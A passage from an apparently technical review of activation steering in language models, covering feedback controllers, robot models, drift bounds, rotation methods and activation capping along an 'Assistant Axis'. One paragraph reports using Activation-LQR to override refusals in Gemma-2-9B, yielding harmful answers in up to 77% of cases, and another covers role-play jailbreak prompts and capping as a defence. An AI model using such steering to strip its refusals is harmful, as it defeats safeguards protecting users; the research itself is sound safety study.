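The researchers also derived an upper bound on the tracking error that grows with each layer's curvature and with the square of the deviation. The measured error stayed below this bound in ten runs, and on jailbreak prompts and Japanese text, where the bound was looser. This is weak evidence for the bound, because the researchers estimated the curvature from the largest errors in similar runs.

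### Results and cost

Skifstad and colleagues tested Activation-LQR against earlier methods and their own online PID controller, which uses the same measured shortfall. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic, with the perplexity of the generated text in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean shifts | PID Steering | Online PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
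| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 (8.95) | 0.50 (8.70) | 0.86 (8.20) | 0.80 (11.68) | 0.18 (12.26) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 (6.74) | 0.72 (7.92) | 0.70 (7.59) | 0.66 (8.10) | 0.12 (8.35) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 (8.96) | 0.04 (22.99) | 0.34 (12.67) | 0.66 (375.94) | 0.12 (22.35) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.30) | 3.64 (10.03) | 3.52 (8.99) | 0.60 (8.17) | 0.12 (9.01) |

Activation-LQR had the lowest toxicity in three of these four models, though often with higher perplexity. The paper describes toxicity reductions of roughly 30 to over 50 times, but its full results range from 5 times in Llama-3.1-70B to 110 times in Llama-3.2-1B. PID Steering did not consistently reduce toxicity more than mean shifts did, although its perplexity was lower in all four models.

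The online PID controller is the most useful comparison for Activation-LQR because it uses the same targets without the model of later layers. On especially toxic prompts, the PID controller reduced toxicity more than Activation-LQR at low values of λ, but in most models the text became incoherent at λ = 2. The text stayed coherent at higher values under Activation-LQR, but the same λ can produce a much smaller dose under one controller than under the other.

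At similar toxicity, Activation-LQR and online PID give mixed results. In Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR reached 1.3% toxicity with 55% of word pairs distinct, while online PID reached 2.7% with 54%. In Gemma-2-9B, online PID did better on both measures, with 1.0% toxicity and 63% distinct pairs, compared with 1.5% and 56% for Activation-LQR. Anticipating later layers may help, but these results do not show a general advantage.

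Activation-LQR also made answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In Qwen2.5-32B, a score combining truthfulness and informativeness rose from 55.3% to 84.7%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. The steering directions came from the benchmark's multiple-choice version, which contains the same questions as the test, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

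The method slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second on one GPU, and its gain matrices added 2.0 GB to the model's 9.6 GB. Storing the vector K(l)v(l) instead of the matrix K(l) would avoid much of this overhead. It would give the same edits with two vectors per layer, and each edit would need only an inner product and a scaled addition. Computing the Jacobians in advance would still take about 4 GB of extra memory for a 14-billion-parameter model, even with the more memory-efficient of two methods.

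### Feedback in robot models

In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to models that predict both future video and a robot's next actions. These models have too many activations to compute full Jacobians, so the team computed the gains in a small subspace built from differences between normal and disturbed inputs. In the model Cosmos-Policy, the top few dimensions of a 64-dimensional subspace captured most of the variation in these differences.

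The team disturbed the robot's camera angle, its gripper's starting position or its camera image, and measured how often the robot still completed its task. Each success rate is an average over five tasks, with a standard error of about 4 or 5 percentage points.

| Model | Disturbance | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
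| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

For image noise in Cosmos-Policy, adding a fixed vector worked better than feedback. Hong and colleagues suggest that the clean and noisy states were so easy to separate that no adjustment was needed. In LingBot-VA, a linear boundary separated disturbed from normal states poorly, and neither method improved performance under image noise, though feedback reduced it much less than the fixed vector did.

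Feedback can also come from the result of the robot's actions. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a controller that continually adjusts steering according to a measured quantity, such as height, with a target of twice the initial height. The controller can respond to errors that no activation measurement would reveal, but only after the robot has started to move.

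### Large edits, wrong targets and missing directions

PID Steering's theory and Activation-LQR's gains both rely on Jacobians at typical desired states. A large edit can move the state to where those Jacobians no longer apply. Activation-LQR can measure the resulting shortfall at the next layer, but it still uses the old gains to compute its correction. PID Steering takes no measurement, so its next vector is the same whether or not the previous edit had the expected effect.

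Feedback towards a wrong target can be harmful. Suppose the component along v(l) averages 10 on undesired prompts and 14 on desired ones. The gap μ(l) is then 4, so at λ = 1 Activation-LQR sets a target of 4 instead of 14 and pushes an average undesired state the wrong way. The target equals the desired average at λ = 1 only if the component averages zero on undesired prompts. A target such as 10 + 4λ would avoid this problem. Even with a sensible target, the method pushes back any state that goes beyond it, which could make an unusually harmless text more toxic.

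A concept may also involve more than one direction or token. When Skifstad and colleagues used Activation-LQR to override refusals in Gemma-2-9B, editing only the last token eliminated explicit refusals, but the model gave the harmful answer in 14% of cases. Applying the same feedback at every token raised this to 77%. The original controller's measurements at the last token could not distinguish suppressing refusal from producing compliance. PID Steering's vectors can include several directions, but they are averages. If two groups of prompts need opposite corrections, the average correction can be close to zero, and the method then corrects neither group.

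## Limiting the accumulated distortion

Even with feedback at every layer, a wrong target or an unexpected reaction can push the state far off course. Theory gives a limit on the total drift that holds for any prompt, but this limit is far too loose to use in a deep model. Practical methods instead limit a narrower quantity, such as the length of the state or its component along one direction.

### The worst-case bound

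Let G_l(z) = z + F_l(z) be what layer l passes on when it receives the state z, before any edit. Suppose a number κ(l) satisfies

‖G_l(x) − G_l(y)‖ ≤ κ(l) ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The smallest such number is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the most that the layer can stretch the gap between any two states. It is also called the layer's gain, which has nothing to do with the gain of a controller. In the drift recursion, the propagated shift and the reaction together equal G_l(u(l) + D(l)) − G_l(u(l)), so

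‖D(l+1)‖ ≤ κ(l) ‖D(l)‖ + ‖d(l)‖

The drift starts at zero, and repeating this step up to the final state gives

‖D(L)‖ ≤ Σ ‖d(l)‖ κ(l+1) κ(l+2) ··· κ(L−1), summed over the edited layers

Each edit contributes its length times the gains of all later layers. This holds for edits of any size, unlike the Jacobian product. If the size of an edit depends on the state, as in ablation, d(l) has to be the edit made in the edited run.

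Suppose a researcher makes 32 edits of length 1, the last at the output, and every layer between them has the same gain κ. The bound on the final drift is then 1 + κ + κ² + ... + κ³¹, which is about 201 for a gain of 1.1, 32 for a gain of 1, and about 9.7 for a gain of 0.9. At 1.1, the first ten edits account for 130 of the 201 and the last ten for only 16, so shrinking the early edits lowers the bound most. At 0.9, the late edits contribute most, with the last ten accounting for 6.5 of the 9.7.

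The same reasoning applies to replacement models. González-Martínez (2025), in *BALF*, proved a bound of this form for image models whose weight matrices have been replaced with cheaper approximations. In the notation for transcoders, his argument splits the error at one layer into

T(u + D) − M(u) = [T(u + D) − T(u)] − e(u)

The reconstruction error e(u) comes from the original run, so a researcher can measure it without knowing the drift. But the bound then uses the gain of the replacement T instead of the original MLP's. T's gain has to be finite, which rules out TopK transcoders, because their output jumps when the selected features change.

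### Why the bound is too loose

The exact Lipschitz constant of a layer is hard to compute, so researchers usually combine bounds for its parts. For a matrix, the constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Normalisation needs a separate argument because its divisor depends on the input. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) proved in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that if two states are at most ε apart, layer normalisation without its learned scale and shift leaves them at most ε/s apart, where s is the smaller of the two states' standard deviations. If s is 0.5, normalisation can double the gap, so an edit that shortens the state can make the next block more sensitive.

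They then extended the argument to gated MLPs, the type in Llama and Qwen, which compute W_d[σ(W_g z) ⊙ W_u z] from the normalised input z. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If σ is the sigmoid function, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, the gain of the MLP with its skip connection is at most

1 + (‖W_d‖ ‖W_u‖ / s)(√n ‖W_g‖/4 + 1)

where n is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, s = 1 and spectral norms of only 1, this is 18. For 32 such MLPs in a row, the product is about 10⁴⁰. The bound for attention is worse, since it includes a term proportional to the number of tokens times the number of dimensions. Adila and colleagues present these results as a loose collection of facts, separate from the paper's main claims.

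Normalisation rules out growth on the scale of 10⁴⁰. The normalised input always has length √4096 = 64, so each MLP in the example writes an output at most 64 long, with or without an edit. Its reaction, the difference between those two outputs, is therefore at most 128 long, and 32 reactions can add at most 4,096 to the drift. The same limit would hold if the two runs had processed unrelated texts, so it doesn't help in judging a particular edit.

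The product of the layers' spectral norms is a loose bound on drift, partly because drift can grow that much only if it leaves each layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound for 32 such layers is 2³², over 4 billion, even though each successive pair leaves the drift unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most stretched directions of successive layers hardly overlap, so the product also greatly exaggerates the possible growth.

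Skip connections add another problem, because a researcher who knows only the spectral norm of the reaction matrix A cannot bound the layer's gain more tightly than 1 + ‖A‖. This bound is never below 1, so the method cannot detect damping. In the ten-layer toy model with a = −0.5, the final drift is just under 2, but the bound is 113, the same as the true drift when a = 0.5.

González-Martínez calls his bound "informative rather than practical" in deep networks, and attributes this to its products of spectral norms. Training a network with constrained norms would tighten the bound, but standard models are not trained this way. The bound also did not prove useful for identifying which layers can tolerate the most error. He tried several ways of weighting layers when deciding how much to compress each one, and none improved on adding up each layer's relative error.

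### Keeping the length of the state fixed

Norm-preserving edits rotate the state without changing its length. In models with root-mean-square normalisation, they also leave the next block's divisor unchanged. The edit can still be large, because rotating a state of length r by an angle θ moves it by 2r sin(θ/2), which is 0.77r for 45 degrees and 2r for a complete reversal. Later layers add their own outputs, so the final state can still have an unusual length.

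Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of angle and length. They define a state's concept score as its cosine similarity to the steering direction. In seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, they steered every token at one layer, three-quarters of the way through the network, towards truthful, positive or non-toxic text. They compared these methods:

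| Method | Length of the state | Concept score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Changes | Varies between tokens |
| Rescaled addition | Fixed | Varies between tokens |
| Fixed-angle rotation | Fixed | Varies between tokens |
| Rotation to a target score | Fixed | Same for every token |
| Addition to a target score | Changes | Same for every token |

Rescaled addition and fixed-angle rotation both preserve length, but at equally high average concept scores, fixed-angle rotation raised perplexity much more. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference to how each method distributes the turn among tokens. The first token may be especially important. In Llama and Qwen models, its state is far longer than other tokens' states, so adding a fixed vector hardly turns it, while fixed-angle rotation turns it as far as any other.

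Changing an activation's length is not always harmful, and preserving it can be worse. Rescaled addition produces the same directions as plain addition, and the two had similar perplexity. Rotation to a target score and addition to a target score also produce the same directions as each other, but at high scores rotation, which preserves length, raised perplexity much more than addition did.

To test this directly, they rotated states to a target score of 0.7 and then multiplied the states' length by a factor β. Raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of steering success changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The best β may be above 1.2, the largest value they tried.

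Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that when a concept takes up more of a fixed-length state, less room is left for other information. This can't explain what happens in the next attention block, because normalisation removes β from the block's input. But later outputs turn a longer state less. If those outputs are partly a response to an unnatural input, reducing their effect could keep the text fluent.

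These experiments steered only one layer, but the formulas show how the methods would behave at several. Suppose the layers share a steering direction and pass the state on unchanged. Fixed rotations of 10 degrees at nine layers would then align a perpendicular state with the steering direction. Rotation to a target score would change the state only at the first layer.

Keeping both the length and the concept score fixed does not prevent damage. Moving a rotated state in directions that changed neither quantity still raised perplexity in almost every case. The increase was largest along directions in which natural states vary a lot and smallest along random ones.

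### Minimising collateral damage

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* treats this sideways freedom as something to optimise. Nguyen and colleagues scale the unedited state u to length 1, as they do the steering direction v, and look for the state x that solves

minimise (x − u)ᵀ S (x − u), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and v·x = γ

S is again the average of hhᵀ over natural states, and the target score γ sets the steering strength. The method, COAST, starts from the ordinary rotation, takes small steps that lower the objective while satisfying both constraints, and then restores the original length.

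A three-coordinate example shows how the best state differs from the one rotation gives. Let u = (1, 0, 0), v = (0, 0, 1) and γ = 0.6. Each coordinate has an average square of 1 in S, and the second and third have a correlation of 0.8. Rotation gives (0.8, 0, 0.6), with a distortion of 0.40. The best state is about (0.72, −0.35, 0.6), with a distortion of 0.23. Because the second and third coordinates usually rise together, lowering the second offsets part of the distortion from raising the third.

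This state with less collateral damage is less natural, because its second and third coordinates now have opposite signs. If natural states average zero, its Mahalanobis distance from their mean is 30% greater than the rotated state's. Low collateral damage in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee that the state stays on-distribution.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm with infinitely small steps reaches the lowest possible cost. For the real algorithm, they prove that sufficiently small steps never raise the cost. Neither result gives an upper bound on the cost, which can be high if the target score is far from the current one. The cost also covers only the edited layer and leaves out how later layers will amplify the change.

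The gains over rotation were small. The table shows averages over a range of steering strengths, with accuracy measured on six benchmarks of 100 questions each.

| Model | Steering success, rotation | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
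| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

COAST had up to 20% higher accuracy than plain addition at the same success rate. But plain rotation performed almost as well as COAST, so most of that advantage probably comes from rotating the state rather than from the weighting. In the sideways experiment, perplexity was usually lowest at the plain rotation, which may explain why COAST improved on it so little. With COAST's extra optimisation, generation is less than 1.5% slower than with plain rotation.

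### Capping a projection

Rotation and COAST change every state that doesn't already have the target score. Activation capping leaves a state alone unless its projection on one direction falls outside a chosen range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used it to stop chat models from slipping out of their usual character. At each layer, they took the average activation when a model answers as its ordinary assistant self and subtracted the average when it plays other characters. They call the resulting direction v the Assistant Axis. The edit is

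x ← x − v · min(v·x − τ, 0)

If the projection v·x is at least τ, the minimum is zero and the edit changes nothing. If v has length 1, the projection is 3 and τ is 5, the edit adds 2v and raises the projection to exactly 5. If v had length 2 and the projection were still 3, adding 2v would raise it to 11, so v must have length 1 for the cap to work as intended.

Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. Their best settings capped layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56–71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, at every token. Capping avoids the overshoot that comes from adding a full steering vector at every layer, because a cap changes nothing if an earlier one has already raised the projection enough.

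The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving the model a character to play. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working. The researchers chose the layers and thresholds using the same harmful-response rates and benchmark scores, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new prompts.

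The cap may also change many ordinary activations, although Anthropic presents it as a light intervention for those that leave the normal range. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of projections from a mixture of ordinary and role-playing responses, which Lu and colleagues say is close to the average for ordinary ones. A floor at that average would change about half of ordinary activations if they are spread evenly around it. The stable benchmark scores suggest that these changes do little harm, but counting the tokens the cap edits would show how selective it is.

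Each cap guarantees only that v·x is at least τ at that layer, with no upper limit on the projection and no constraint on the rest of the state. In ordinary chats, all the components that distinguish one character from another together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and the cap limits a single direction. Capping at 16 layers therefore does not bound the total drift. The layers after the last cap can also lower the projection again.

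### What a usable bound would need

The sum-of-products bound and the normalisation lemma are proved, but the limits they give in deep models are too large to be informative. Rotation and capping give exact guarantees about length or projection, but only at the edited layer. The stability theorem for PID Steering covers average errors under conditions that trained models may not meet. Everything known about fluency, accuracy and harmful answers comes from experiments on particular models at particular edit strengths.

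Comparing one edited run with one unedited run gives the exact drift for a single prompt, so no bound is needed there. A bound is useful for untested prompts. To be tight enough, it would have to use gains for the states and directions that the edited model reaches, rather than the worst case over all possible states. It would also have to cover every token, since attention can carry drift from edited tokens to others.

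The bound would then have to connect drift to output, and the normalisation lemma makes this step fairly easy. Let w_a and w_b be the rows of the output matrix for two tokens, with the learned scale folded in. A final drift of length ε changes the difference between their logits by at most

‖w_a − w_b‖ ε/s

The most likely token cannot change as long as this is smaller than its lead over every other token. For example, if ‖w_a − w_b‖ = 1, s = 2 and token a leads token b by 3 logits, b cannot overtake a unless the drift has length at least 6.

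A statistical limit is more realistic than a proof that covers every prompt. Suppose a researcher fixes all the edits and their strengths, then measures the final drift on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts. If none exceeds a limit set in advance, there is 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of prompts from the same source would exceed it. This test needs no assumption about gains or additivity, because every run includes all the edits. The result does not cover prompts from another source, and someone trying to break the model will look for prompts that a random sample misses.
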